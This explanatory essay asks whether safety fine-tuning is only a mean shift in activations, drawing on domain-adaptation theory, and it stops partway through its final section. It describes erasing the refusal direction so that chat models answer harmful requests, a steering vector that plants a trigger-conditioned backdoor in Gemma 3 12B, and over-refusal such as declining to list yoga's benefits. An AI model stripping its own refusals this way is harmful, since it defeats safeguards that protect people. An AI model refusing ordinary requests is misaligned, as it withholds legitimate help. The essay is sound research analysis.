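# Is safety training only a mean shift that can be undone? A view from domain adaptation

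## What does it mean to call safety training a mean shift?

Safety fine-tuning comes late in a language model's training and teaches it to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, where its only task is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They then train it on much smaller sets of examples that show how an assistant should reply. The base model is the model as it was before the fine-tuning being discussed.

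Safety fine-tuning is known to be fragile. Harmful answers can return after further training on harmless data, or after someone alters the model's internal states. One explanation, the mean-shift account, is that safety training only moves the average of those internal states and leaves their spread and shape alone, so moving the average back undoes it. Whether this account is true depends a good deal on how one interprets it.

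The internal states in question are activations. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and the activation at each layer is the vector, or ordered list of numbers, that the model holds for that token. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied OLMo-2 1B, a small open model whose activations have 2,048 numbers each. Each activation can be pictured as a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and taking one activation from each of a thousand prompts gives a cloud of a thousand points. The mean-shift account is about the position and shape of such clouds.

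Refusal is the most visible behaviour that safety fine-tuning adds. Models often refuse with a stock phrase. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026), half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to 1,000 harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". Many recent systems instead explain what is wrong with the request and suggest an alternative. Refusal has to be selective, because a model that declined everything would be safe but useless. Declining a harmless request is an error called over-refusal.

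Statisticians summarise a cloud of points by its moments. For a single number x, the first moment is the mean, μ = E[x], where E stands for the average over the population. The second moment around the mean is the variance, σ² = E[(x − μ)²], which measures spread. The third and fourth describe shape. The third gives the skewness, E[(x − μ)³]/σ³, which is zero for a symmetric distribution. The fourth gives the kurtosis, E[(x − μ)⁴]/σ⁴, which grows when much of the spread comes from a few points far from the mean. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and two tight, equal clumps have a kurtosis close to 1. For a vector h, the mean is also a vector, and a covariance matrix, Σ = E[(h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ], replaces the variance. It contains one variance for each coordinate and one covariance for each pair of coordinates.

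Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that tries to make a predictor learned on one distribution, the source, work on another, the target. For instance, a spam filter trained on one company's mail has to handle different vocabulary at another company. Moment matching methods make the two distributions agree in mean, covariance or higher moments, and the theory behind them concerns how much agreement is enough for the predictor to work on the target. The activations of a base model and its tuned successor form such a pair of distributions, as do one model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Few papers on refusal draw this parallel, so most statements that apply the theory to safety training are inferences from two separate literatures.

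### The refusal direction

The mean-shift account owes much of its appeal to one simple quantity. The refusal direction is the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean activation on harmless prompts:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) computed such a vector for 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Adding the vector to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and erasing it stops the model from refusing harmful ones.

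A difference of means compares only the first moments of two clouds of activations, so it does not show whether they also differ in spread or shape. Labunets defines a residual for each harmful prompt as its activation minus the harmless mean. The average of these residuals is exactly the refusal direction, which leaves out their scatter around that average. The scatter may still matter even if the refusal direction works well in experiments.

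### Three readings

"Mean shift" can stand for three different claims, and evidence for one need not be evidence for another.

Under Reading A, safety training is a constant shift, meaning that the tuned model's activations differ from the base model's by the same vector on every prompt: h(tuned) = h(base) + v. This is a very small edit because, as *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out, adding a fixed vector to activations is equivalent to changing a bias, the constant that a layer adds after multiplying its input by its weights.

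Reading B compares harmful and harmless prompts only within the tuned model. On this reading, the harmful cloud is the harmless cloud moved by r, so the two have different means but the same covariance, skewness and kurtosis. If that is right, one vector accounts for the whole difference between the two kinds of prompt.

Reading C compares the two models again, but separately for harmful and harmless prompts. In this reading, training moves the harmful cloud and leaves the harmless one where it was.

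Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) give the most thorough test of reading A in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, but for fine-tuning in general. Their benchmarks cover reasoning, knowledge and behaviours such as answering in a given language or persona, but not refusal. For each input, they subtract the base model's activation from the tuned model's. They then split this difference into its average over all inputs and a remainder that varies by input. Because the remainder averages to zero, the total squared length of the differences is the sum of the squared lengths of the two parts over all inputs. The average's share of that total measures how close the change is to a constant shift. They fine-tuned 18 language models with LoRA, a method that trains only a small addition to each weight matrix. The average accounted for 83% of the total squared length on 17 reasoning and knowledge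 tasks and 71% on nine behaviours. Full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, gave 81% on the tasks.

These shares are weaker evidence than they seem. A weight update ΔW adds the vector ΔWz to an activation z. If μ is the mean activation, that vector is the sum of a constant part, ΔWμ, and a part that varies with the input, ΔW(z − μ). When activations share a large mean, almost any update will therefore push all inputs in roughly the same direction. A control in the same paper supports this. LoRA updates with random weights pushed inputs along their own shared vector with an average cosine of 0.84 on the tasks, where 1 means exactly the same direction, compared with 0.91 for the trained updates.

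Their interventions are stronger evidence. With only the shared vector left, the models kept 85% of the task gains from fine-tuning. A single constant vector per layer, trained from scratch, reached a mean accuracy of 0.746, compared with 0.745 for LoRA and 0.620 for the base models, so a constant shift is enough on these tasks. But removing the shared vector still left between 61% and 84% of the gains, depending on the method of removal.

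### What a constant shift can and cannot do

If reading A held exactly at some layer, every activation h there would become h + v, and the mean μ would become μ + v. Each activation's deviation from the mean would not change, because (h + v) − (μ + v) = h − μ. Covariance, skewness and kurtosis depend only on these deviations, so they would also stay the same, both for all prompts together and for any subgroup. The two class means would both move by v, so their difference r would not change. A constant shift therefore cannot create a refusal direction at the layer where it acts, or lengthen an existing one.

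A constant shift can still produce selective refusal if the base model already separates harmful from harmless prompts and later layers respond to that separation. For example, suppose harmless prompts have an activation h of 0, harmful ones have an activation of 2, and a later unit that drives refusal outputs max(0, h − 3). The base model refuses nothing, because neither group reaches 3. Adding 2 to every activation moves harmless prompts to 2 and harmful ones to 4, so the unit fires only for the harmful ones. Adding 4 instead pushes both groups past the threshold, which causes over-refusal. If both groups had started at the same point, adding a constant could not have separated them.

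Gröger and colleagues prove a general version for small vectors. Let G be the function computed by the later layers. To first order, adding a vector b to the activation h(x) changes the output by J(h(x))b, where J(h(x)) is the matrix of G's rates of change at h(x). This matrix can differ between inputs with different activations, so the same vector can affect them differently, and that difference comes entirely from the unchanged layers of the base model.

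This can happen in attention, the operation by which one token draws information from earlier ones. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained one vector for the model Gemma 3 12B and added it to every prompt. The model then picked risky options when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safe options when it did not, with close to 100% accuracy on unseen examples. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes what the final token attends to, so that it picks up the trigger when there is one. The trigger lost its effect when they restored the base model's attention queries, which select earlier tokens, and this supports their explanation. The experiment shows that one vector can produce this behaviour, but the result may not generalise, because the test examples all resembled the training data and the same model did badly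 when asked whether it had a backdoor.

Starting every reply with the same tokens can act much like adding the same vector to the activations for every request. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes a base model from the OLMo family whose replies all start with the same few tokens. When the opening was an apology, the model refused both safe and unsafe requests, including a question about stopping a Python process. When the opening was built around "Okay", the model refused more selectively, closer to how the tuned OLMo models do. The opening carried no information about the request, so the selectivity had to come from the base model.

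### Do base models already separate the two kinds of prompt?

Base models seem to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts before safety training, though it is unclear how well this has been measured. Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes, classifiers that draw one flat boundary through activation space, on the base version of Llama-3-8B. The probes told 300 harmful prompts from 300 harmless ones with about 99.7% accuracy, and did equally well on two versions of the model after safety fine-tuning. But the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so a probe could score highly by picking up topic or phrasing, as Zhang and colleagues warn. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) had earlier found that harmful and harmless queries are largely separable even without a safety prompt, but it studied models that already had instruction or chat training,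 so its result bears on base models only indirectly.

Behaviour is better evidence that something downstream uses the separation. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested three base models and found that they refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. The chat versions refused 90% and 3%. These results contradict Arditi and colleagues' statement that refusal develops only in fine-tuning, although an appendix to their paper already reports that base models express the refusal direction on harmful prompts.

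Recent pretraining data contain transcripts of ChatGPT refusing requests, which might explain why base models refuse. However, one of the three models, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on data collected before ChatGPT's release and still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were blunter than those of its chat version, and the refusal directions transferred less well between the two. A comment under the post reports a 13% refusal rate for Pythia-12B, an older model with public training data. These rates are rough because they depend on the wording around the request and on a count of stock opening phrases.

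In OLMo-2 1B, by contrast, Labunets found little refusal in the base checkpoint on 60 harmful prompts, and a working refusal direction by the end of supervised fine-tuning, the first stage after pretraining. This result is compatible with reading A, because the toy model above also refused nothing until the constant was added. A base model would count against reading A if its two clouds coincided, or if nothing downstream responded to the gap between them.

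Kissane and colleagues also directly tested something close to reading A by adding a refusal direction to the activations of base models. The refusal rate on harmful requests rose above 88%, but the models could also be pushed into refusing harmless requests. This over-refusal corresponds to the shift of 4 in the toy example, and it suggests that if safety fine-tuning does work by a constant shift, the shift has to be about the right size.

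### Moving only the harmful prompts

The main source for reading C is *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* by Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), who trained small models on an artificial language. Each input combined a task with some material, as an English request might combine "design" with "bicycle" or "bomb", and only the combination made an input unsafe. Safety fine-tuning then taught the models to answer unsafe inputs with a single "null" token. The researchers measured how strongly the change in a weight matrix acted on each kind of input, and found a clear effect on unsafe inputs and one close to zero on safe inputs. Moving the weights gradually from their old values to their new ones mostly changed how the models handled unsafe inputs.

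This experiment used an artificial language with one fixed refusal token, so it is about as clean a case as one could build. The same researchers found that harmful and harmless prompts also form more distinct clusters in the chat versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 than in the pretrained versions. But chat models have also learned to follow instructions, which plausibly changes their activations on every prompt, including harmless ones. Readings A and C could then both describe the same finished model fairly well. A would fit if the base model is the pretrained one, and C would fit if the base model already follows instructions and has only refusal left to learn. No experiment here tests that directly, but it is a reason to ask which base model a given result refers to.

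### The same training, measured three ways

A one-dimensional example with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts shows a statistical consequence of Reading C. Before training, the activations of both classes follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The pooled distribution of all prompts is therefore the same bell curve, with a kurtosis of 3. Training adds 4 to every harmful activation and leaves the harmless ones unchanged.

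The pooled mean is now 2, and each class is centred 2 away from it. The pooled variance is the variance within each class plus the squared distance from the class mean to the pooled mean, or 1 + 2² = 5. The average fourth power of the distance from the pooled mean is 2⁴ + 6 × 2² × 1 + 3 = 43. Dividing this by the squared pooled variance gives a kurtosis of 43/25 = 1.72. Changing only the mean of one class, and nothing about the other, has therefore raised the pooled variance from 1 to 5 and lowered the kurtosis from 3 to 1.72.

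| Population | Mean | Variance | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either class before training | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Harmless prompts after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Harmful prompts after training | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Pooled after training, half harmful | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1.72 |
| Pooled after training, one in ten harmful | 0.4 | 2.44 | 1.21 | 4.78 |

The last row describes the same training tested on a different mix of prompts, one in ten of them harmful. The pooled kurtosis now goes up instead of down, and the distribution becomes lopsided. Someone who looked only at pooled figures could therefore report that safety training flattens the distribution of activations or that it gives it a long tail, depending on the mix of prompts.

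The same thing happens in thousands of dimensions. If a fraction p of the prompts is harmful, the pooled covariance is

Σ(pooled) = pΣ(harmful) + (1 − p)Σ(harmless) + p(1 − p)rrᵀ

where r is again the refusal direction. The last term adds variance along r and along no other direction. What is a difference in means when one looks at the two classes separately is therefore a feature of the covariance when one looks at them together. A constant shift, as in reading A, adds nothing to any of these terms.

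Whether safety training changes more than the mean therefore depends on whether we measure the harmful class alone or the pooled data. A pure mean shift of the harmful class can change the pooled covariance, but it can't change the covariance of the harmful class itself. Jain and colleagues report a change of this second kind. As safety fine-tuning went on, the unsafe cluster stretched along a single dominant direction, while the safe cluster roughly kept its shape.

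## What does domain adaptation say about matching moments?

Two sets of activations can differ in mean, covariance and shape, but some of these differences may not affect what a model does. If later layers depend only on position along one direction, a change in spread along another doesn't affect their output. Domain adaptation has a theory of which differences affect a predictor, and by how much.

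### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on how often a predictor goes wrong in a new domain:

ε(target) ≤ ε(source) + ½d + λ

Here ε is the share of a domain's inputs that the predictor labels wrongly. The predictor comes from a fixed family, such as all linear classifiers, and λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single predictor in that family achieves. If no predictor in the family does well on both domains, λ is large, and a low source error is no reason to expect a low target error.

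The discrepancy d depends on the family too. Any two predictors in the family disagree at some rate on the source and at some rate on the target, and d is twice the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs. Two domains can therefore differ a lot and still have a small discrepancy, as long as the differences barely change how often any two predictors in the family disagree.

To prove the bound, let h be the predictor and h* the best shared predictor. Wherever they disagree on the source, one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most ½d higher than on the source. Since h can be wrong on the target only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is also wrong, its target error is at most their target disagreement rate plus the target error of h*. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

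Suppose a spam filter is wrong on 5% of the source company's mail. The filter in the family with the lowest combined error is wrong on 1% of the source mail and 2% of the target mail, so λ is 3%. Suppose also that, for any two filters in the family, the rate at which they disagree differs by at most 10 percentage points between the source mail and the target mail. The first filter's error on the target mail is then at most 5 + 10 + 3 = 18%, and may be much lower. The version of the bound for finite samples adds a term that shrinks as the samples grow.

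Nobody can measure λ without labels from the target, and practitioners mostly assume it is small. Measuring the discrepancy requires no labels. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a quantity of this kind by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier's error rate is e, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right.

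The mean-shift account is complicated by the fact that matching the means of two distributions can still leave a discrepancy between them, even when every predictor in the family is linear. The bound uses the regions where two predictors disagree, and these have more complicated shapes than the regions each predictor defines. For example, two thresholds on a line disagree on the interval between them. The discrepancy therefore depends on how much of each distribution lies in such an interval, which can differ even when the means match.

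### Distances built from moments

Many methods try to shrink the discrepancy during training. They add a penalty to the ordinary loss on the source domain. The penalty is some distance between the network's activations on the two domains, so the network learns to represent both similarly. The domain classifier's success could serve as the penalty, but that requires training a second network with its own settings. Distances based on moments are simpler to compute.

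Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, starts from a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two activations are. If x and x′ are independent draws from the source and y and y′ from the target, then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)]

With the plain dot product as the kernel, this is only the squared distance between the two means, ‖μ(source) − μ(target)‖². With the squared dot product, the distance for single numbers is the squared difference between E[x²] and E[y²], which is the squared difference of the variances when both groups have mean zero. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−β‖x − y‖²). Zellinger, Lughofer and colleagues (2017) explain in *Central Moment Discrepancy (CMD) for Domain-Invariant Representation Learning* that using this kernel amounts to comparing weighted sums of all the moments. The weights depend on β, which is hard to choose without target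 labels, and the basic method requires computing the kernel for every pair of examples.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, works on the covariance. The original method, from *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (2015), first whitens the source features, which means rescaling them until they have unit variance in every direction and no correlations. It then "re-colours" them with the covariance of the target. A later version for deep networks uses a penalty instead, which *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021) gives as

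L = ‖C(source) − C(target)‖² / 4d²

where d is now the number of features, C is a covariance matrix, and the squared norm adds up the squares of all the matrix's entries. CORAL takes no account of anything above the second moment, a limitation that *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges while reporting that the method works fairly well in practice.

Central moment discrepancy, or CMD, compares the moments one order at a time. For activations whose coordinates all lie between a and b, Zellinger and colleagues define it as

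CMD = ‖E[X] − E[Y]‖ / |b − a| + Σ ‖c_k(X) − c_k(Y)‖ / |b − a|^k

where the sum runs over k = 2, 3, 4 and so on, and c_k collects the central moments of order k, the averages of k-fold products of deviations from the mean. If all the terms are zero, the two distributions are identical.

Their longer paper, *Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks via Moment Alignment* (Zellinger, Moser and colleagues, 2017), explains why it matters to use deviations from the mean. If two distributions have the same shape and means of 0.5 and 0.6, their averages of x² differ by 0.11, and their averages of x³ and x⁴ differ as well. A distance that used these raw moments would count the same shift again at every order, whereas CMD counts it only once, in the difference between the means. The paper also points out that CMD cut off at k = 2 is a weighted sum of the dot-product MMD and a CORAL-style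 distance between covariances.

These distances therefore respond very differently to a constant shift.

| Distance | What it compares | After a constant shift | When only the variance differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, dot-product kernel | Means | Above zero | Zero |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | All moments, in weighted sums | Above zero | Above zero |
| CORAL | Covariances | Zero | Above zero |
| CMD | Mean, then each central moment | Only the first term is above zero | The first term is zero, later ones are not |

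Zellinger and colleagues also prove that the most each order can add to CMD falls as the order rises. For a single coordinate the ceiling on the term of order k is

2 × [ (1/(k + 1)) × (k/(k + 1))^k + 1/2^(k+1) ]

The bound is 0.55 for the second order, 0.34 for the third, 0.23 for the fourth and 0.17 for the fifth. It is loose. At the second order, for example, two variances on an interval of length one can differ by at most 0.25, because neither can exceed 0.25. Much of the decline comes from the scaling, since dividing by |b − a|^k turns every deviation into a fraction, and fractions shrink when raised to higher powers. The result justifies stopping the sum after a few orders, but it doesn't show that a classifier would gain little from the higher moments.

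The version of CMD that people train with compares moments one coordinate at a time and only up to a fixed order, so it misses correlations. For example, two Gaussian distributions in the plane can both have mean 0 and variance 1 in each coordinate, but a correlation of +0.8 in one and −0.8 in the other. They tilt in opposite directions, but each coordinate has the same distribution in both, so this version of CMD is zero.

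Matching moments still often helps. In one of Zellinger and colleagues' experiments, the source data were three classes of points in the plane, and the target data were shifted and rotated copies of them. A small network trained only on the source classified 86.7% of target points correctly, and adding the CMD penalty raised this to 99.7%. The penalty also reduced the number of hidden units whose activations differed significantly between the domains from 13 of 15 to five. They also found that matching higher moments improved on matching the mean alone.

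### Why a few matched moments are not enough

Two distributions can agree on several moments and have almost nothing in common. Let x be 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Its odd moments, including the mean, are 0 by symmetry. Its variance is 2 × (1/6) × 3 = 1, and its fourth moment is 2 × (1/6) × 9 = 3. A standard normal distribution has the same first five moments. The two first differ at the sixth moment, which is 9 for x and 15 for the normal distribution. Yet a predictor that checked for the three values could tell them apart without error.

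Researchers who work on moment matching know this problem well. In *On generalization in moment-based domain adaptation*, Zellinger, Moser and Saminger-Platz (2020) prove that similar moments guarantee a low target error only under further conditions. Each distribution must be spread out, with nearly the highest entropy its moments allow. Its density must also be smooth, with limits on how far the log-density can rise or fall and how sharply it can bend. The three-point distribution meets neither condition. If both conditions hold and the moments are close enough, the total difference between the two densities is at most a constant times the difference in moments, plus a term for how far the entropies fall below their maximum.

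The constant grows exponentially with the number of moments. In the paper's worked example, which uses five moments, five coordinates and a tiny network, the guarantee requires 6.3 billion samples from each domain and a moment distance below 10⁻¹¹, and it holds with a probability of only 80%. One of the example's error terms is 0.014. This term grows with the square root of the number of coordinates, so it would be 0.29 for the 2,048 coordinates of OLMo-2 1B's activations. The theorem therefore explains what kind of distribution makes moment matching safe, but it can't certify anything about a real language model.

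The same paper gives an example of two narrow bell curves that have nearly equal means but hardly overlap. With means of 0.50 and 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.001, the curves lie ten standard deviations apart, and a single threshold separates them almost perfectly. The length of a mean shift is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with the spread along the same direction.

*Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2018) replaces d in the error bound with differences between moments. For any tolerance, matching some finite number of moments is enough to bring this term within it, but the theorem doesn't give that number, and it multiplies the differences by constants of unknown size. λ also remains in the bound, and matching moments can increase it.

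### Matching distributions whose labels differ

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, built a simple case in which this happens. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 above −½ and 0 below it. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 below 3/2 and 0 above it. Answering 1 between −½ and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, is correct in both domains. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both evenly between 0 and 1, so every moment matches. But above ½ the correct label is now 1 for source inputs and 0 for target inputs, and below ½ it is the reverse. Any predictor that uses the shifted inputs is therefore wrong about each point in exactly one domain, so its source and target error rates add up to 1.

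Matching only translated each domain, but in terms of the bound, this reduced the discrepancy to zero and raised λ from 0 to 1.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a general lower bound, for the case where the two domains contain different proportions of each label:

ε(source) + ε(target) ≥ ½ (D(labels) − D(representations))²

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The result applies when the labels differ at least as much as the representations. If half of the source mail is spam but only a tenth of the target mail is, D(labels) is 0.38, so with perfectly matched representations the two error rates add up to at least 0.07.

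A direct argument gives a stronger result here. If the representations match, the filter flags the same share of mail in both domains. It should flag 50% in one and 10% in the other, so its two error rates must add up to at least 40 percentage points. If every input in one domain has label 1 and every input in the other has label 0, they add up to at least 100 points. This is the case when one domain contains harmful prompts to refuse and the other contains harmless prompts to answer.

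Experiments have found milder forms of the same problem. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to recognise digits across three datasets with different digit frequencies, using a domain classifier to align the representations. Accuracy on the target rose quickly for the first few iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source kept improving. Peng and colleagues tested moment matching on about 600,000 images in six styles, from photographs to quick line drawings. The networks trained on labelled images in five styles and unlabelled images in the sixth, the target. On average, moment matching raised accuracy on the target from 32.9% to 41.5%, but when the quick line drawings were the target, accuracy fell from 13.3% to 5.2%. Peng and colleagues note that their basic method assumes that labels will line up once the inputs do, which may not hold.

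### Moving the mean or reshaping the cloud

Moment matching can also work on a finished model, by transforming its activations. The simplest transformation is a translation, which adds the same vector to every activation in a group. An affine map multiplies each activation by a matrix before adding a vector, so it can also stretch, squeeze and shear the group.

Suppose the source has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and the target has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting 4 from every source value matches the means but leaves the source twice as spread out as the target. The affine map (x − 4)/2 matches both the mean and the standard deviation. For example, a source value of 8 is two standard deviations above the source mean. Subtracting 4 moves it to 4, which is four standard deviations above the target mean, while the affine map moves it to 2, which is two above.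 Neither map changes the skewness or kurtosis, so matching those would need a nonlinear map.

The versions for vectors are

translation: h → h + μ(target) − μ(source)

affine map: h → μ(target) + W(h − μ(source))

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, derived the matrix W that matches the covariance while moving the activations as little as possible:

W = S^(−½) (S^½ T S^½)^½ S^(−½)

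S and T are the covariance matrices of the source and the target, and the power ½ means the matrix that gives the original when multiplied by itself. In one dimension, W is the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. In general, applying W to the source changes its covariance from S to WSW, which multiplies out to T.

The two tilted clouds with correlations of +0.8 and −0.8 show what W does. The first has a variance of 1.8 along the rising diagonal and 0.2 along the falling one, and the second has the reverse. W shrinks the first cloud to a third of its width along the rising diagonal and triples it along the falling one. Both means are zero, so the translation does nothing. CORAL's whitening and re-colouring would also produce the right covariance, as would many other matrices, because rotating a whitened cloud doesn't change its covariance. Of these, Singh and colleagues' W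 moves the points by the smallest average squared distance.

They also proved that translation matches the means with the smallest average squared movement. This quantity is the squared length of the average movement plus the variance of the movements around that average. Matching the means determines the first term, and the second is zero only if every point moves by the same vector. This is a reason for the common practice of steering a model with a single vector, but only if the goal is just to match the means.

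Singh and colleagues compared the two maps on short biographies, using a classifier that predicted which of 28 professions a person had. They mapped the representations of men onto those of women and trained the classifier on the result. For each profession, they measured how often the classifier was right about men and about women in that profession, then combined the differences into one figure, the gap.

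| Model | Gap, unchanged | Gap, mean matched | Gap, mean and covariance matched | Accuracy, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.799, 0.797, 0.785 |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 | 0.676, 0.670, 0.660 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 | 0.786, 0.797, 0.783 |

Matching the mean accounts for about three quarters of the improvement in GPT-2 but less than a tenth in Llama 2, where it barely helps until the covariance matches too. So the effect of a mean shift seems to depend heavily on the model, even for the same task and data.

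Covariance affects the profession classifier's decisions even though the classifier is linear, probably because it decides by comparing a score with a threshold. If two groups have equal means, their average scores are equal, but their pass rates can still differ. For example, if both groups have normally distributed scores that average one point below the threshold, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, about 16% of the first group and 31% of the second will pass.

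Matching covariance didn't always make a difference. When Singh and colleagues predicted the sentiment of tweets in two dialects of American English, both maps removed the link between dialect bias in the training data and bias in the classifier, and worked about equally well.

In the last experiment, on text generation, Singh and colleagues fitted both maps to take toxic comments towards non-toxic ones. They applied each map to GPT-2 large at every generation step where its last hidden state was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one, and generated 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 prompts. The toxicity rate fell from 25% to 16% with the mean matched and to 9% with the covariance matched as well. The text also became less fluent, as perplexity under a larger model rose from 24.7 to 28.0 and 30.7 respectively. Other methods reduced toxicity further, the best to 2%, but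 they needed extra training or gradient computations during generation.

Both maps push one group towards the other, which is not the same as erasing the difference between them. Singh and colleagues warn that a model that can no longer distinguish toxic from non-toxic text might produce more toxic text.

### What equal means hide

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves an exact condition for erasure: no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if all the classes have the same mean activation. A constant guess gives every input the same prediction, such as a 50% chance of belonging to either class. Beating it means achieving a lower average loss, and the result holds for any loss function that is convex in the classifier's score (never curves downward), such as the one used in logistic regression.

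One direction of the proof replaces every activation with the mean of its class. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score, which for a linear classifier is the score at the class mean. If all the classes share one mean, the classifier can therefore do no better than giving everything that same score, which is a constant guess. For the other direction, the means differ. At the best constant guess under the logistic loss, the gradient with respect to the classifier's weights is proportional to the difference between the means, so a small change in the weights lowers the loss.

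An affine map therefore achieves linear erasure if its matrix sends the difference between the class means to zero. Ablating a difference-of-means direction, such as the refusal direction, does this. Among such maps, LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least. It whitens the activations, removes the direction of the mean difference, and undoes the whitening. With two classes, it removes at most one direction.

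The guarantee holds for the population used to compute the means, but it can fail within a subgroup. Suppose 80% of patients with a chest tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of patients without a tube. Let one coordinate of an X-ray's representation be 5 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, minus 3 if there is a tube. Its mean is 5 × 0.8 − 3 = 1 for patients with a tube and 5 × 0.2 = 1 for those without. Yet among patients with the same diagnosis, the coordinate is always 3 lower for those with a tube, so it can be used to predict the tube perfectly.

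*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of leak in practice. After LEACE erased chest-tube status from X-ray representations, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The same kind of leak occurred with pairs of facial attributes in photographs, in all four image models tested. The usual overall check missed more of the leak when the two attributes were more strongly associated.

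Classes with equal means can also differ in spread. The translation in the earlier one-dimensional example left a wide class with variance 4 and a narrow class with variance 1, both centred on 0. Suppose both are bell curves and equally common. The best logistic regression on x has a weight of zero and assigns a probability of one half to every input, so it can't distinguish the classes. But values far from 0 are more likely to come from the wide class. The two densities are equal where x² = (8/3) ln 2, or |x| ≈ 1.36. Classifying inputs outside that range as wide and those inside it as narrow is right for 50% of the wide class and 83% of the narrow one, or about 66% overall.

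The theorem is about convex losses, and accuracy isn't one, so a linear classifier can still be more accurate than chance. For example, a single cut chosen to maximise accuracy could label everything above 1.36 "wide" and the rest "narrow", and would be right about 58% of the time. He and colleagues make a similar point about measures of ranking. A probe fitted to its optimum with the logistic loss gives every input in the fitting data the same score, but other linear scores may still carry some information.

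A neural network can exploit the difference in spread with just two ReLU hidden units, which can compute the absolute value of x as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Squaring also works, because the average of x² is 4 in one class and 1 in the other, so a linear probe on x² finds a difference in means.

The Ben-David bound also reflects the difference in width. If one class is the source, the other is the target, and the predictors are thresholds on x, then half the discrepancy is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same interval. The gap is largest for the interval from −1.36 to 1.36, which contains 83% of the narrow distribution and 50% of the wide one, so half the discrepancy is about 0.32 even though the means are identical.

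## Why does removing the refusal direction bring harmful answers back?

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a small change to a model's activations, erasing the refusal direction, could undo most of its refusal training. The 13 chat models they tested refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions before the change. Afterward, the models largely stopped refusing, and a separate classifier judged many of their replies unsafe. When the researchers added the direction instead, one model declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

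The edit affected refusal far more than anything else Arditi and colleagues measured. For the largest model in each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics moved by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. They point out that this test covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss.

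### Harmless prompts as the source, harmful prompts as the target

Domain adaptation offers an explanation, though the parallel is an inference, since Arditi and colleagues don't describe their finding in these terms. In this parallel, harmless prompts are the source domain, harmful prompts are the target, and the predictor is the later part of the model, which turns activations into an answer or a refusal. It answers nearly all harmless prompts and refuses most harmful ones. Engineers normally use domain adaptation to make a predictor do on the target what it does on the source, but here that would be a safety failure because the model would answer harmful prompts.

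The later layers receive only activations, so they can treat two prompts differently only if their activations differ. If an edit moves the activations of harmful prompts to where those of harmless prompts lie, the later layers should process both alike, and the model should answer. It can answer because it learned the relevant facts and skills in pretraining, and safety training mostly taught it when not to use them. The small changes in test scores fit this explanation, as does Kissane and colleagues' finding that base models refused only about half of harmful requests.

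The same reasoning explains why adding the direction causes refusal. Adding it gives the harmless prompts the same mean as the harmful ones, so the later layers treat them as harmful.

### The three terms of the bound

Under the Ben-David bound, the target error is at most the source error plus half the discrepancy between the two domains plus λ, the lowest combined error that any one predictor can achieve on both. If we count every refusal as an error, even refusal of a harmful request, the bound limits how often the edited model can refuse harmful requests.

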